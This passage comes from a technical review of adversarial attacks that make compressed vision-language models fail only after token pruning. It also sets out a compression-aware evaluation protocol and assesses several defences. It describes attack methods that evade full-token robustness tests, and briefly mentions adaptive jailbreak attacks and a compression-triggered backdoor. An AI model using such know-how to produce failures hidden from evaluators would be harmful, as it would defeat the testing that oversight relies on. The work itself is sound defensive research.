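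The team would also need to report all four counts from the invented example, including the answers that compression corrects, and repeat the test with random noise at each bound. Subtracting the rate under noise from the rate under attack would estimate how much the attacks add to the ordinary fragility of a compressed model.

The team could find out how many of the remaining failures come from token selection by making the compressor keep the tokens it had chosen for the clean image, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues did with noisy images. Unlike the oracle, this method does not require knowing the correct answer.

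## How far the findings carry to deployed systems

The second point in dispute is whether laboratory results predict the risk to deployed systems. Most of the evidence comes from LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model, and the largest effects occur when the attacker knows the compressor's exact settings. An attacker outside the laboratory may guess those settings wrongly, may have to prepare the attack image on a different model, and will probably face a model newer than LLaVA-1.5.

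### When the attacker guesses the settings wrongly

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues prepared CAA images for retention rates of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then tested them at rates between 0.2 and 0.7. The attack stayed strong when the compressor kept as many tokens as the attacker had assumed, or fewer. When it kept more, the selection again included tokens from unaltered parts of the image, which weakened the attack. Guessing the wrong layer also weakened it, but about three fifths of the sensitivity gap remained.

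On a server that compresses more when it is busy, an adversarial image prepared for light compression would probably still work under heavy load, but one prepared for heavy compression would lose much of its effect when the server is quiet.

CIRA depends less on guessing the token budget correctly, because the attacker supplies only a range of possible budgets. Li and colleagues tried six ranges on POPE with VisionZip, the narrowest from 32 to 64 tokens and the widest from 32 to 384. The average rate of compression-specific failures stayed between 16.8% and 18.6%. The range affects only the half of the attack that protects the tokens' content. The other half tries to reverse the whole ranking, so it doesn't depend on where the cutoff falls.

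### Attacks prepared on another model

CIRA and FATA both need access to at least the target's vision encoder. Yan and colleagues leave open whether their images would work on a model the attacker cannot access. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested this with a version of CAA prepared on a surrogate model, and report an average sensitivity gap of 29.97%.

The table shows part of their results on POPE, in per cent. The column headings name the surrogate first and the target second. The averages in the fifth row cover all 23 compression settings in the published table.

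| Compression in the target | LLaVA to LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA to Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen2.5-VL to LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, keeping 10% | 51.1 | 52.0 | 48.3 |
| Layer 2, keeping 20% | 43.6 | 39.4 | 39.4 |
| Layer 2, keeping 30% | 16.9 | 21.0 | 22.1 |
| Layers 2, 8 and 16, keeping 70%, 35% and 17.5% | 13.8 | 15.0 | 20.8 |
| Average gap | 29.9 | 27.7 | 27.9 |
| Accuracy retained with all tokens | 89.0 | 86.0 | 81.5 |

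LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT are closely related, so the other two columns are a harder test, and the gap in them is almost as large. The compressor's method of scoring tokens also made little difference. When the target ranked visual tokens by attention from several words of the question instead of the last one, the gap changed by at most 8 points and sometimes widened.

However, these images differ greatly from those in the other experiments. The attack relies on an added border that covers about 30% of the image's patches and may take any colour, while the picture inside it may change by up to 16/255. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues argue that such a border can pass for a natural margin, but a viewer would still see it, so the result provides little evidence about changes too small to notice. The border also makes the attack less stealthy, since the uncompressed models lose between 11% and 19% of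 their accuracy.

The size of the border probably explains the sharp fall between the second and third rows. A compressor that keeps 20% of the tokens can take them all from the border. At 30%, the border would have barely enough tokens, and any part of the picture that ranks well is kept. An operator who keeps a third or half of the tokens at the first step is therefore much less exposed to this version of the attack.

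The attacker also needs a rough idea of how heavily the system compresses. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues assumed an average retention rate between 0.1 and 0.4 and listed the configurations that published compressors allow in that range. The layers they attacked cover more than 80% of those configurations. The list excludes systems that compress before the language model, as VisionZip does.

On LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, HSJA and RayS, two older attacks that learn only from the model's answers, produced sensitivity gaps between −12.5% and 9.7%, against 31.0% to 42.8% for the transfer attack. The paper's explanation is that every change to the image also changes which tokens survive, so the older methods have no stable target to optimise against. That may be right, but the comparison put HSJA and RayS at a disadvantage. They were limited to image changes of 32/255 and to 600 queries, although attacks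 of this kind often need tens of thousands of queries.

### CIRA on Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5

Li and colleagues repeated their tests on Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, two openly available models from 2025. They prepared each image using the target model's own encoder, so they tested whether newer models have the weakness but not whether attacks transfer to them from other models. The table gives averages over the four compressors and all tested budgets, calculated from the published results.

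| Under CIRA | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success with all tokens (%) | 6.9 | 13.2 | 9.8 |
| Compression-specific failures, POPE (%) | 19.2 | 8.5 | 6.3 |
| Compression-specific failures, MME (%) | 17.2 | 8.1 | 7.5 |
| Compression-specific failures, TextVQA (%) | 24.6 | 37.9 | 23.7 |
| Accuracy lost with all tokens (points) | 2.4 | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Accuracy lost after compression (points) | 11.2 | 11.2 | 6.4 |

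On POPE and MME, the newer models, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, have less than half as many compression-specific failures as LLaVA-1.5. CIRA also harms them more when they keep all their tokens, so it is less selective. Compression adds nearly nine points to the accuracy loss from CIRA on LLaVA-1.5, but only about two on Qwen3-VL and one and a half on InternVL3.5. On POPE, InternVL3.5 loses slightly less accuracy with compression than without it.

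Compression alone ruins Qwen3-VL's performance on TextVQA, the apparent exception with a failure rate of 37.9%. The model answers 88.6% of the questions correctly with all its tokens, but only 28% to 53% after compression, depending on the compressor and budget. No sensible operator would use this compression on images of text. The paired test excludes questions that the model gets wrong after compression alone, but many of the remaining questions are probably close to failing too.

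The results for CAA support this reading. At the same small bound of 4/255, CAA causes compression-specific failures in only 3.4% of eligible TextVQA questions on LLaVA-1.5, but in 36.4% on Qwen3-VL, nearly as many as CIRA. With VisionZip the figure is 41.5%, although CAA manipulates attention inside the language model and VisionZip selects tokens before the language model starts. CAA is therefore unlikely to have caused these failures by disrupting VisionZip's ranking. A better explanation is that almost any small change to the image would overturn these answers, which a test with random noise on the same questions could confirm.

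The ranking of the compressors does not carry over to the newer models either. PruMerge has the highest failure rate under CIRA on all three benchmarks with LLaVA-1.5, but the lowest on POPE and MME with both newer models. Each compressor had to be adapted to the newer models' token formats, which may have changed how PruMerge behaves. Robustness figures for LLaVA-1.5 are not a sound basis for choosing a compressor for Qwen3-VL.

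Ordinary attacks still work well on the newer models. With all tokens kept, VEAttack and CAGE turned 37% to 80% of the correct answers on Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 into wrong ones, depending on the benchmark. As with LLaVA, an attacker who only wants wrong answers does not need the model to compress its tokens.

### FATA on Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5

The FATA results seem to point the other way. Yan and colleagues report much higher conditional blinding rates on newer models, including Qwen3.5-9B, released in 2026.

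| Under FATA or its adapted versions | LLaVA-1.5 | InternVL3.5 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-token accuracy retained (%) | 96.3 | 93.9 | 99.3 |
| Conditional blinding rate (%) | 22.1 | 40.4 | 46.4 |
| Clean accuracy with a third of the tokens (%) | 90.0 | 86.0 | 80.7 |
| Extra accuracy loss with a third of the tokens (points) | 2.0 | 5.1 | 7.6 |

The last row shows how many more points the attack costs after compression than with all tokens.

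The columns do not compare the models fairly because the attackers had different access. On LLaVA-1.5, FATA used only the encoder. On Qwen3.5, Yan and colleagues gave the attack access to the whole model and the correct answers, and prepared each image against all four compressors in turn. For InternVL3.5, they adapted the attack to the way the model splits images into tiles.

The blinding rates were also measured under very heavy compression. The newer models kept one ninth of their tokens on open-ended questions and one eighteenth on multiple-choice ones, as in most of the LLaVA-1.5 tests. At these levels, LLaVA-1.5 retained at least 80% of its clean accuracy, but Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5 retained only about 73% of theirs. Their accuracy fell from around 90% to 65.1% and 66.4%, respectively.

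The results with a third of the tokens are more relevant to an operator, because the compressed models still work reasonably well at that level. On Qwen3.5, the attack lowers the score by 0.6 points with all tokens and by 8.2 with a third of them. A well-informed attacker can therefore cause hidden failures in a 2026 model at a compression level an operator might plausibly use. The CIRA results suggest that an attacker with access only to the encoder does much less harm to newer models, at least on tasks the models can still do after compression.

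### Whether built-in merging helps

Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 merge neighbouring patches before the language model receives them. InternVL3.5 turns a tile of 448 by 448 pixels into 256 tokens, so each token covers a square 28 pixels wide, compared with 14 in LLaVA-1.5. Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggested that merging of this kind explains CAGE's small advantage on Qwen2.5-VL.

This merging is always on, so a robustness test with "all tokens" already includes it. The mismatch between test and deployment arises only when an operator adds another compressor.

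It is unclear whether merging also protects a model against that second compressor. InternVL3.5's lower failure rates on POPE and MME are consistent with this, but it differs from LLaVA-1.5 in its encoder, language model and token format. In the CIRA tests, InternVL3.5 also kept between an eighth and a half of its tokens, while LLaVA-1.5 kept between 6% and a third. When InternVL3.5 kept 25% and LLaVA-1.5 kept 22%, InternVL3.5 had a lower average failure rate on POPE (5.9% against 16.0%) and MME (7.6% against 13.0%), but a higher one on TextVQA (25.1% against 20.3%).

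Merging may make further compression riskier for small text. Merging removes much of the duplication between neighbouring tokens, so a discarded token is less likely to have a near-copy among those kept. The steep fall in clean TextVQA accuracy is consistent with this. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to train two versions of a model that differ only in the merging step, and attack both.

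### Evidence from systems in use

The models in these experiments all have published weights, and the researchers installed the compressors themselves. The results show what could happen if an operator added VisionZip or FastV to such a model, but not how many operators have done so.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues write that practical systems have adopted attention-based token selection, citing two 2025 announcements of DeepSeek-V3.2. This is weak support for their case, because DeepSeek-V3.2 is a text model with sparse attention, in which each new token attends to a selected subset of the earlier ones. The unselected tokens stay in memory, and later tokens can still select them. FastV, by contrast, deletes rejected tokens for all later layers, and the argument about permanent mistakes depends on that deletion.

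Attacks on a commercial service face further obstacles. If the service's encoder is private, the attacker cannot use CIRA or the encoder-only version of FATA directly and has to rely on attacks transferring from another model. Many services also resize or re-encode uploaded images, which alters the pixels the attacker adjusted. But an operator who builds on an open model, keeps its encoder unchanged and adds a published compressor gives the attacker nearly the same conditions as in the CIRA experiments. The laboratory results are a reasonable guide for such an operator, provided they come from the same model and compressor.

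### Video, screens and vehicles

Video creates the greatest need for compression. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues note that LongVA, a long-video model, turns 128 frames into more than 18,000 visual tokens. Yet the CIRA experiments cover only single images, and Li and colleagues leave open whether their attack would remain specific to compression when the evidence is spread over several frames or conversation turns.

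Repetition between video frames could make an attack harder or easier, depending on the compressor. If a compressor drops a road sign from one frame, it may keep the sign in the next, and the model can still answer. But some video compressors save tokens by removing whatever repeats. If such a compressor kept the sign only once and an attack displaced that copy, the later frames would not replace it.

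Zhang, Zhang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a driving scene in which the compressed model loses the critical cues and wrongly answers "Yes", causing a crash. Their measurements, however, come from question-answering benchmarks, and their attacks set exact pixel values in a digital image. An attacker at the roadside can usually change only the scene in front of the camera, and the effect would have to survive changes in distance, angle and light.

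Agents that operate a computer by reading its screen are closer to the tested conditions, because a web page can display an image with exact pixel values. They also depend on small text, which heavy compression damages most, so TextVQA is the most relevant of the benchmarks for them. Even without an attack, Qwen3-VL's TextVQA results are a reason to avoid heavy compression in these agents.

### Quantisation and cache compression

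Operators also save memory by quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, and by compressing the cache of intermediate results that the language model keeps for each token. The mismatch argument applies only partly to these methods. Quantisation drops no visual tokens, so an attacker wastes no effort on discarded ones and has no top-K cutoff to exploit, but the rounding it introduces can still change a borderline answer.

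Cache compression can either store every entry with fewer bits, which resembles quantisation, or delete the entries that seem least important, which is a kind of token dropping. With deletion, a bad ranking could again remove something the answer needs. The damage might be smaller than with FastV if the deletion happens after the question has passed through all the layers, because the words of the question could by then have taken in information from the whole image. Later questions about the same image would not have that advantage.

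Li and colleagues, citing Sun and colleagues, say that average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers when a vision-language model is accelerated. The paired test would also reveal such changes in a quantised or cache-compressed model, if the evaluator ran each image through both that model and the original.

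## What a compression-aware evaluation would include

A robustness test of a compressed model should cover the deployed system, with the compressor on and at every token budget that can occur in service. The protocol below combines steps from the studies discussed so far with others that address gaps in their experiments.

| Step | What the evaluator does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | States what the attacker knows about the encoder, compressor, budget and language model | Published in all the attack studies |
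| 2 | Lists every compressor, budget and layer setting that can occur in service | Inferred, because the studies chose their own settings |
| 3 | Measures clean accuracy at each setting, and accuracy without the image | Published by Zhang, Liu and colleagues |
| 4 | Runs each attacked image with all tokens and after compression, and counts the answers that compression breaks and those it corrects | Paired runs published by Li and colleagues and Yan and colleagues; counting corrections is inferred |
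| 5 | Uses random noise, an ordinary attack and compression-aligned attacks, and reports the worst result | Attacks published; combining them question by question is inferred |
| 6 | Tests budgets that the attacker did not expect | Published by Zhang, Liu and colleagues and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues |
| 7 | Runs refusal benchmarks at each setting, with harmless instructions as a control | Benchmarks published; the control is inferred |
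| 8 | Attacks every defence with an attack designed against it | Published by Li and colleagues for their own defence |

### Access and settings

An evaluation should not rank attacks with different levels of access together. Li and colleagues report CAA's results alongside those of the encoder-only attacks but leave CAA out of the ranking, because it also uses the question and the language model. An evaluator can do the same, and choose the access level that fits the service. If a product is built on a published encoder, the evaluator should assume that attackers have at least encoder-only access.

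Evaluators need to list the compression settings carefully, because operators can now turn on token pruning in ordinary serving software. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) give several examples in *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*. NVIDIA's TensorRT Edge-LLM and Intel's OpenVINO GenAI let operators set the share of image tokens to prune. Tencent's AngelSlim offers FastV, VisionZip, DivPrune and VisPruner, and vLLM can prune video tokens. Pruning does not change the model's weights, so a test report that identifies only the weights does not show which system the evaluator tested. The same paper reports that a model can carry a hidden trigger that works only under compression, so operators should test third-party models with the compressor on.

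For each compressor, the list should give the layer or layers where it acts, the scoring rule, and the share of tokens kept at each stage. It should also record whether the compressor merges the dropped tokens and whether the surviving tokens keep their position numbers or receive new ones, since both choices affect what the language model receives. The evaluator should run the operator's own implementation because a research version may differ in these details.

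A service that adjusts its token budget to the load needs results for each budget, because an average can hide the worst one. Suppose a system keeps 192 tokens 90% of the time and 32 tokens when it is busy. Zhang, Liu and colleagues report that VisionZip's accuracy on TextVQA under CAGE is 24.6% at 192 tokens and 17.9% at 32. The average over time is 23.9%, close to the result for 192 tokens. But an attacker can wait for a busy period, or create one by sending many requests.

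### Choosing the questions

Researchers mostly judge compressors on benchmarks designed for general perception and reasoning. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Using the Right Benchmark*, which appeared at the ACL 2026 conference on computational linguistics, tested how well these benchmarks suit the purpose. They compared four compressors with a much cruder way of saving tokens, which is to shrink the image. Their model, Qwen2-VL-7B, accepts images of different sizes and produces fewer tokens for smaller ones. To remove a share C of the tokens, they divided each side of the image by D, where

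1/D² = 1 − C

Halving each side removes 75% of the tokens, and dividing each by ten removes 99%. The table shows the percentage of original performance retained, averaged over eight benchmarks. PruMerge+ is a variant of PruMerge, and DART removes tokens that largely duplicate others.

| Tokens removed | Smaller image | FastV | VisionZip | PruMerge+ | DART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91.0 | 83.2 | 84.9 | 82.7 | 83.9 |
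| 88.9% | 77.6 | 70.2 | 72.5 | 71.0 | 71.6 |
| 93.75% | 71.0 | 62.1 | 62.2 | 59.5 | 63.2 |
| 99% | 55.4 | 38.0 | 47.3 | 37.4 | 45.4 |

Shrinking the image beat every compressor at every compression level. Liao and colleagues conclude that many benchmark questions need only a coarse overview of the image, so they are a poor test of whether a compressor kept the right details. Charts are the main exception. With 88.9% of the tokens removed, the model scored 48.4 on ChartQA with VisionZip and 24.8 with the smaller image. Compressors do not always do better on text, however. On OCRBench at the same level, the model scored 48.8 with the smaller image and 25.1 with VisionZip.

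Whether a question requires fine visual detail matters for security as well as accuracy. If a blurred overview is enough to answer it, many different selections of tokens will probably support the right answer, and an attack that displaces a few of them won't change the result. A benchmark full of such questions would understate compression-specific failures.

Liao and colleagues propose sorting questions into easy ones, which the model answers correctly from a smaller version of the image, and hard ones, which it does not. With 75% of the visual tokens removed, the model got 87.2% of the easy questions and 49.8% of the hard ones right using VisionZip, and 85.5% and 53.6% using DART. VisionZip retained slightly more performance overall, but DART did better on the hard questions, which need detail. An evaluator could report attack results separately for the two groups. Shrinking the image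 cannot be compared with other methods this way, because the model by definition gets every hard question wrong from the smaller image.

The black-image filter that Yan and colleagues used for FATA deals with a different problem, lucky guesses. They removed duplicate images, fixed one question for each remaining image, and kept the first 1,000 questions in each set that passed the filter. They did not use attack results or answers produced under compression to choose the questions, so the filter could not directly favour their attack.

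Their development data suggest how much the choice of questions matters. Under FATA, LLaVA with VisionZip at 64 tokens answered 87.6% of unfiltered TextVQA questions correctly, compared with 70.9% of filtered ones. At 16 tokens, the figures were 68.8% and 30.6%. Yan and colleagues attribute the differences to the questions, but they give no clean accuracy for the unfiltered set, so some of the gap probably reflects the effect of compression without an attack. The unfiltered set was also unusually easy. The model scored 95.0% on it under attack with all its tokens, while Zhang, Liu and colleagues measured 57.5% on clean TextVQA images.

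Yan and colleagues filtered the questions using LLaVA's answers, and another model may guess different ones, so an evaluator should repeat the filter for each model. Accuracy on the filtered set also no longer reflects the mix of questions that a service receives. Evaluators should therefore report accuracy on both sets, using the filtered set to study the effect of compression and the unfiltered set to estimate what users would experience.

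The questions should match how the system will be used. An agent that reads screens should be tested on small text, and an assistant that describes photographs should be tested on single, distant objects as well as whole scenes. The evaluation should include at least one benchmark on which the model scores low without the image, as LLaVA does on TextVQA.

Compression can make a model refuse harmful requests more or less often, so the evaluation would also include MM-SafetyBench and FigStep. It would add harmless instructions in the same visual format to check that the model can still read the image.

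### Running the attacks

An evaluator needs several attacks because each reveals a different kind of damage. On TextVQA with VisionZip, CAGE turned 71.4% of LLaVA's correct answers into wrong ones when the model used all its visual tokens, but caused compression-specific failures on only 4.9% of eligible questions. For CIRA, the corresponding figures were 10.6% and 22.2%. An evaluator who used only CAGE would miss most of the failures that compression adds, while one who used only CIRA would think the model much more robust than it is.

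The worst result across several attacks can mean either the lowest accuracy under any single attack or the share of questions that the model answers correctly under every attack. The second measure is stricter, because an attacker who can send all the images needs only one of them to work. Suppose a model answers 55% of the questions correctly under one attack and 50% under another. The lowest accuracy is 50%, but the two attacks may cause errors on different questions, so the share answered correctly under both could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. The evaluator can calculate that share only by recording the answer to each question under each attack.

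Encoder-only attacks keep the computation manageable because the attacked image does not depend on the compressor. The evaluator can prepare it once and use it at every setting, as Li and colleagues did. A service with two compressors at four budgets each has nine settings, including full-token inference. Testing three attacks on 1,000 images then requires 3,000 attacked images and 27,000 answers, plus 9,000 answers on clean images. Li and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single consumer graphics card. Attacks that use knowledge of the compressor, such as CAA, require more computation because they need new images for each setting.

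For CAGE, the evaluator also has to choose the range of budgets that the attack assumes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest setting the lower end to the smallest budget the operator wants to withstand and the upper end to the largest one expected in service. This is a sensible default for finding the most damage. A second run should deliberately use a wrong range, because their pilot showed that an attack aimed at too few tokens can make the system look more robust than it is.

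### What each measure can hide

No single number covers accuracy, robustness and the cause of the failures. The measures below work best side by side.

| Measure | What it shows | How it can mislead on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy after compression | What compression costs without an attack | It can stay high at a budget where robustness has already fallen. |
| No-image accuracy | How many answers the model can guess | It is only a baseline and does not measure robustness. |
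| Robust accuracy | How often the system is right under a given attack | It combines lucky guesses, ordinary errors and failures caused by compression. A weak attack raises it. |
| Conditional robust accuracy | The share of clean accuracy that survives | It can rise simply because compression lowers clean accuracy. |
| Attack success with all tokens | Whether a full-token test would reveal the attack | A low value can look like safety when the damage appears only after compression. |
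| Sensitivity gap | How much more of the accuracy the attack destroys after compression | It compares averages, so broken and corrected answers cancel out. |
| Compression-specific failure rate | How often compression turns a right answer into a wrong one | It leaves out corrected answers, and it is low for attacks that already break the full model. |
| Conditional blinding rate | The same, among questions that survive the attack with all tokens | A stronger attack leaves fewer questions in the denominator, which can put attacks in the wrong order. |
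| Refusal rate | How often the model declines harmful requests | It can rise because the model no longer understands the request. |

### How precise the results are

Most of these studies use 1,000 questions per benchmark. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval extends on each side by about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 1,000 questions and 45% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55/1,000), or 3.1 percentage points. A measured 45% is therefore compatible with a true accuracy between about 42% and 48%. Halving the interval takes four times as many questions, and narrowing it to one point on each side would take about 9,500.

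Some published differences are no larger than this. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried four ranges of assumed budgets for CAGE on VQA-v2. As the range widened, robust accuracy at 32 tokens went from 42.0% to 45.4%, then 43.1%, then 45.8%. It would be hard to explain each change, and chance alone may account for the rises and the fall.

Comparing two settings requires a different calculation because the evaluator asks the same questions about the same images at both. Most answers will not change. Only those that do are informative about the difference between the settings, and the two accuracies are not enough to calculate how many there are.

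For example, in the CAGE results on VQA-v2 with VisionZip, robust accuracy was 49.4% with all tokens and 46.5% with 192, a difference of 2.9 points, or 29 questions. The published figures do not show which answers changed, so the two cases below are invented to match the accuracies.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Right with all tokens, wrong after compression | 49 | 149 |
| Wrong with all tokens, right after compression | 20 | 120 |
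| Net loss | 29 | 29 |
| 95% interval for the loss, in points | 2.9 ± 1.6 | 2.9 ± 3.2 |

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired answers, uses only the first two rows. If compression made no net difference, each changed answer would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. With b answers broken and c corrected, the test statistic is

(b − c)/√(b + c)

and values above 1.96 are significant at the usual 5% level. In Case A the result is 29/√69, or 3.5, which is strong evidence that compression does harm. In Case B it is 29/√269, or 1.8, which is not significant. A test that treated the two accuracies as separate samples would give 1.3 in both cases and miss the effect in Case A. This is another reason to publish the corrected answers along with the failures.

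Results can look more certain than they are when a benchmark asks several questions about each image. A single attacked image may corrupt all the answers about it, so 1,000 questions carry less information than 1,000 independent trials. Yan and colleagues avoid this by using one question per image. An evaluator who keeps several should calculate the confidence interval by resampling whole images, each with all its questions.

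Picking the worst of many settings also exaggerates the damage, because the lowest of 50 noisy results is probably low partly by chance. The evaluator should search for the worst setting on one set of questions and measure it again on another.

### Attacks designed against the defence

Testing a defence with an attack designed for an undefended system reveals little, because a real attacker can study the defence and change tactics. The classic demonstration is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), in which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences for image classifiers accepted at a leading machine learning conference that year. Seven worked at least partly by making gradients useless to the attacker, for instance by adding a step that gradients cannot pass through. The researchers replaced such steps with smooth approximations, or averaged over the defence's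 random choices, and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

Top-K selection obstructs gradients in a similar way, although nobody designed it as a defence. An evaluator who runs a standard attack through the whole compressed model could mistake the attack's failure for robustness.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also list warning signs that an attack has failed for this reason. One is that random changes find errors that the gradient search misses. Another is that the attack does not improve when the evaluator allows larger changes to the image. The CAGE results on VQA-v2 seem to show the second sign. With VisionZip at 64 tokens, accuracy was 41.2% at a bound of 4/255 and 42.2% at 8/255. A more benign explanation is the blind floor, the accuracy the model reaches without the image. An evaluator would need that no-image baseline to tell a failed attack from one that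 had reached the floor.

Researchers have since had to relearn this lesson for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and against instructions hidden in a model's input. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

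Li and colleagues applied the principle to compression in 2026. They redesigned CIRA to target their own VisionZip defence, with the same access and bound, and the failure rate under the defence rose from 3.4% to 12.7%. The new version reached a 17.0% failure rate against undefended VisionZip. Measured this way, the defence prevents about a quarter of the failures, compared with four fifths in the first test.

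Even the lower figure may overstate the protection, because a better adaptive attack may exist. A report on a defence should therefore describe what the evaluators tried and how much effort they spent. It should also give the adaptive attack's result without the defence. Otherwise, a badly built attack that fails even on the undefended model can make the defence look strong.

### A sample report

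Published figures for VisionZip are complete enough to fill in most of a short report.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | LLaVA with 576 visual tokens |
| Compressor | VisionZip, before the language model, with a tenth of the budget used for merged tokens in the CAGE tests |
| Attacker's access | Vision encoder only |
| Questions | 1,000 from TextVQA, not filtered for dependence on the image |
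| Attacks | VEAttack and CAGE at 2/255; CIRA at 4/255 on a separate sample of 1,000 |
| No-image accuracy | 10.3% |
| Attack success with all tokens | 10.6% for CIRA |
| Refusals | No result, because the two refusal studies tested other compressors |
| Missing | Corrected answers, results under random noise, and worst result per question |

The next table gives the results in per cent. The accuracies come from Zhang, Liu and colleagues, and the failure rates from Li and colleagues. The fifth column gives the share of the image's contribution that remains under CAGE, corrected for guesses as in the earlier VQA-v2 results. This column and the intervals are calculated from the accuracies.

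| Visual tokens | Clean | VEAttack | CAGE | Contribution surviving CAGE | Compression-specific failures, CIRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 57.5 | 34.7 | 26.5 ± 2.7 | 34 | – |
| 192 | 56.9 | 34.1 | 24.6 ± 2.7 | 31 | 11.4 |
| 128 | 57.0 | 33.5 | 21.6 ± 2.6 | 24 | 18.2 |
| 64 | 54.8 | 32.0 | 18.3 ± 2.4 | 18 | 27.4 |
| 32 | 49.3 | 30.3 | 17.9 ± 2.4 | 19 | 31.7 |
| 16 | 45.8 | 27.2 | 15.8 ± 2.3 | 15 | Not tested |

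An operator who saw only the clean column would probably choose 128 tokens, which lowers accuracy by half a point and removes more than three quarters of the visual tokens. Testing with VEAttack would not change that decision, because under that attack the model is only 1.2 points less accurate with 128 tokens than with all of them. Under CAGE, it is 4.9 points less accurate. Treating the two CAGE results as separate samples, the cautious choice without the paired counts, gives an interval of 4.9 ± 3.7 points, which still excludes zero.

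At 192 tokens, the loss under CAGE is only 1.9 points, and it is impossible to tell from these figures whether it is real. At the same budget, CIRA causes compression-specific failures in about one eligible question in nine, although its larger bound makes the two columns hard to compare. An operator worried about attacks has a reason to prefer 192 tokens to 128, and a stronger reason to avoid 64.

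CAGE does most of its damage even when the model keeps every token, so compression is still not this system's main weakness. A more robust vision encoder with similar clean accuracy, if one were available, would help more than turning off the compressor.

### Standards and legal duties

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, is voluntary, so it does not oblige developers to test the deployed configuration. It does call for performance to be measured and "demonstrated for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)". If a service compresses its visual tokens, a test with the compressor off would hardly meet that description.

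The European Union's AI Act will bind providers of high-risk systems once that part of the law applies. Article 9 requires them to test such systems "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Article 15 requires an appropriate level of robustness and consistent performance throughout the system's life. It also requires measures, where appropriate, against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which covers the attacks described here.

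Neither text mentions token compression, so whether they require testing with the compressor on is a matter of interpretation. A natural reading of the AI Act is that it does, because its duties apply to the whole system, not only the model's weights. A provider that tested LLaVA with 576 tokens and then sold a product that keeps 64 would have tested a different system from the one it sold. The case is harder when a customer turns on pruning later, in serving software the provider does not control. A provider can prepare for this by stating which compressors and token budgets its tests covered.

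## Defences that change how tokens are selected

An operator who finds that compression makes a model less robust can keep more tokens or turn the compressor off, but both options slow the model down. Four published defences instead keep the same number of tokens and change which ones are selected. The third point of dispute is whether they can do this without losing the accuracy and speed that justify compression. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried two of the defences and think that robust selection sacrifices informative tokens. Wang and colleagues claim that their defence preserves both accuracy and speed. Li and colleagues' defence also lost little accuracy, but it stopped far fewer failures once the attacker took it into account.

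### Two defences against CAGE

Robustness-aware selection favours tokens whose importance stays steady when the image changes slightly. The compressor makes four copies of the image, adds weak random noise to each (on a scale of 1/255), and measures how much attention each token receives from the class token. It then gives each token the score

s = mean attention − β × standard deviation of attention

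and keeps the K tokens with the highest scores. The factor β sets the penalty for instability, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues used a value of 2. In the invented example below, the compressor has room for one of two tokens.

| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Mean | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Token B | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

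Token B receives more attention on average, so ranking by the mean would keep it. But the attention it receives varies so much between copies that the penalty removes two thirds of its score, so the compressor keeps token A instead.

The stochastic candidate pool makes token selection hard to predict. The compressor takes the 2K highest-ranked tokens and draws K of them at random, so each candidate has a 50% chance of being kept. With a budget of 64, it draws 64 tokens from the top 128. Because the draw changes from run to run, the model may give different answers to the same question about the same image.

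Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested both defences with VisionZip on 1,000 VQA-v2 questions. The table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy under CAGE, in per cent.

| Visual tokens | Clean, no defence | Clean, robustness-aware | Clean, random pool | Robust, no defence | Robust, robustness-aware | Robust, random pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 74.5 | 74.1 | 74.3 | 49.4 | 48.2 | 50.7 |
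| 192 | 73.4 | 72.7 | 72.8 | 46.5 | 49.9 | 48.6 |
| 128 | 72.1 | 70.9 | 72.1 | 45.1 | 50.0 | 47.6 |
| 64 | 69.3 | 68.3 | 69.1 | 43.0 | 48.4 | 46.6 |
| 32 | 68.4 | 66.9 | 68.0 | 43.1 | 45.3 | 46.1 |
| 16 | 63.2 | 61.9 | 63.5 | 42.7 | 45.5 | 42.8 |

At 64 tokens, robust accuracy rises from 43.0% to 48.4% with robustness-aware selection and to 46.6% with the random pool. Treating the results as independent samples gives 95% intervals of 5.4 ± 4.4 and 3.6 ± 4.4 points for these gains, so only robustness-aware selection shows a gain that chance is unlikely to explain. At 16 tokens, the random pool gains 0.1 point, or one question in 1,000, which is well within sampling error.

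The row for 576 tokens also indicates how noisy the results are. The compressor keeps every token there, so neither defence should change the result, yet robust accuracy is 1.2 points lower with robustness-aware selection and 1.3 points higher with the random pool. Differences of about a point elsewhere in the table therefore mean little.

The random pool may fail at 16 tokens because CAGE targets every token in it almost equally. At that budget, the pool holds the top 32 tokens, and CAGE calculates a survival probability of 0.91 for even the last of them. A random draw therefore mostly replaces one damaged token with another. At a budget of 64, the survival probability falls to 0.37 by the end of the pool, so some candidates are probably less damaged.

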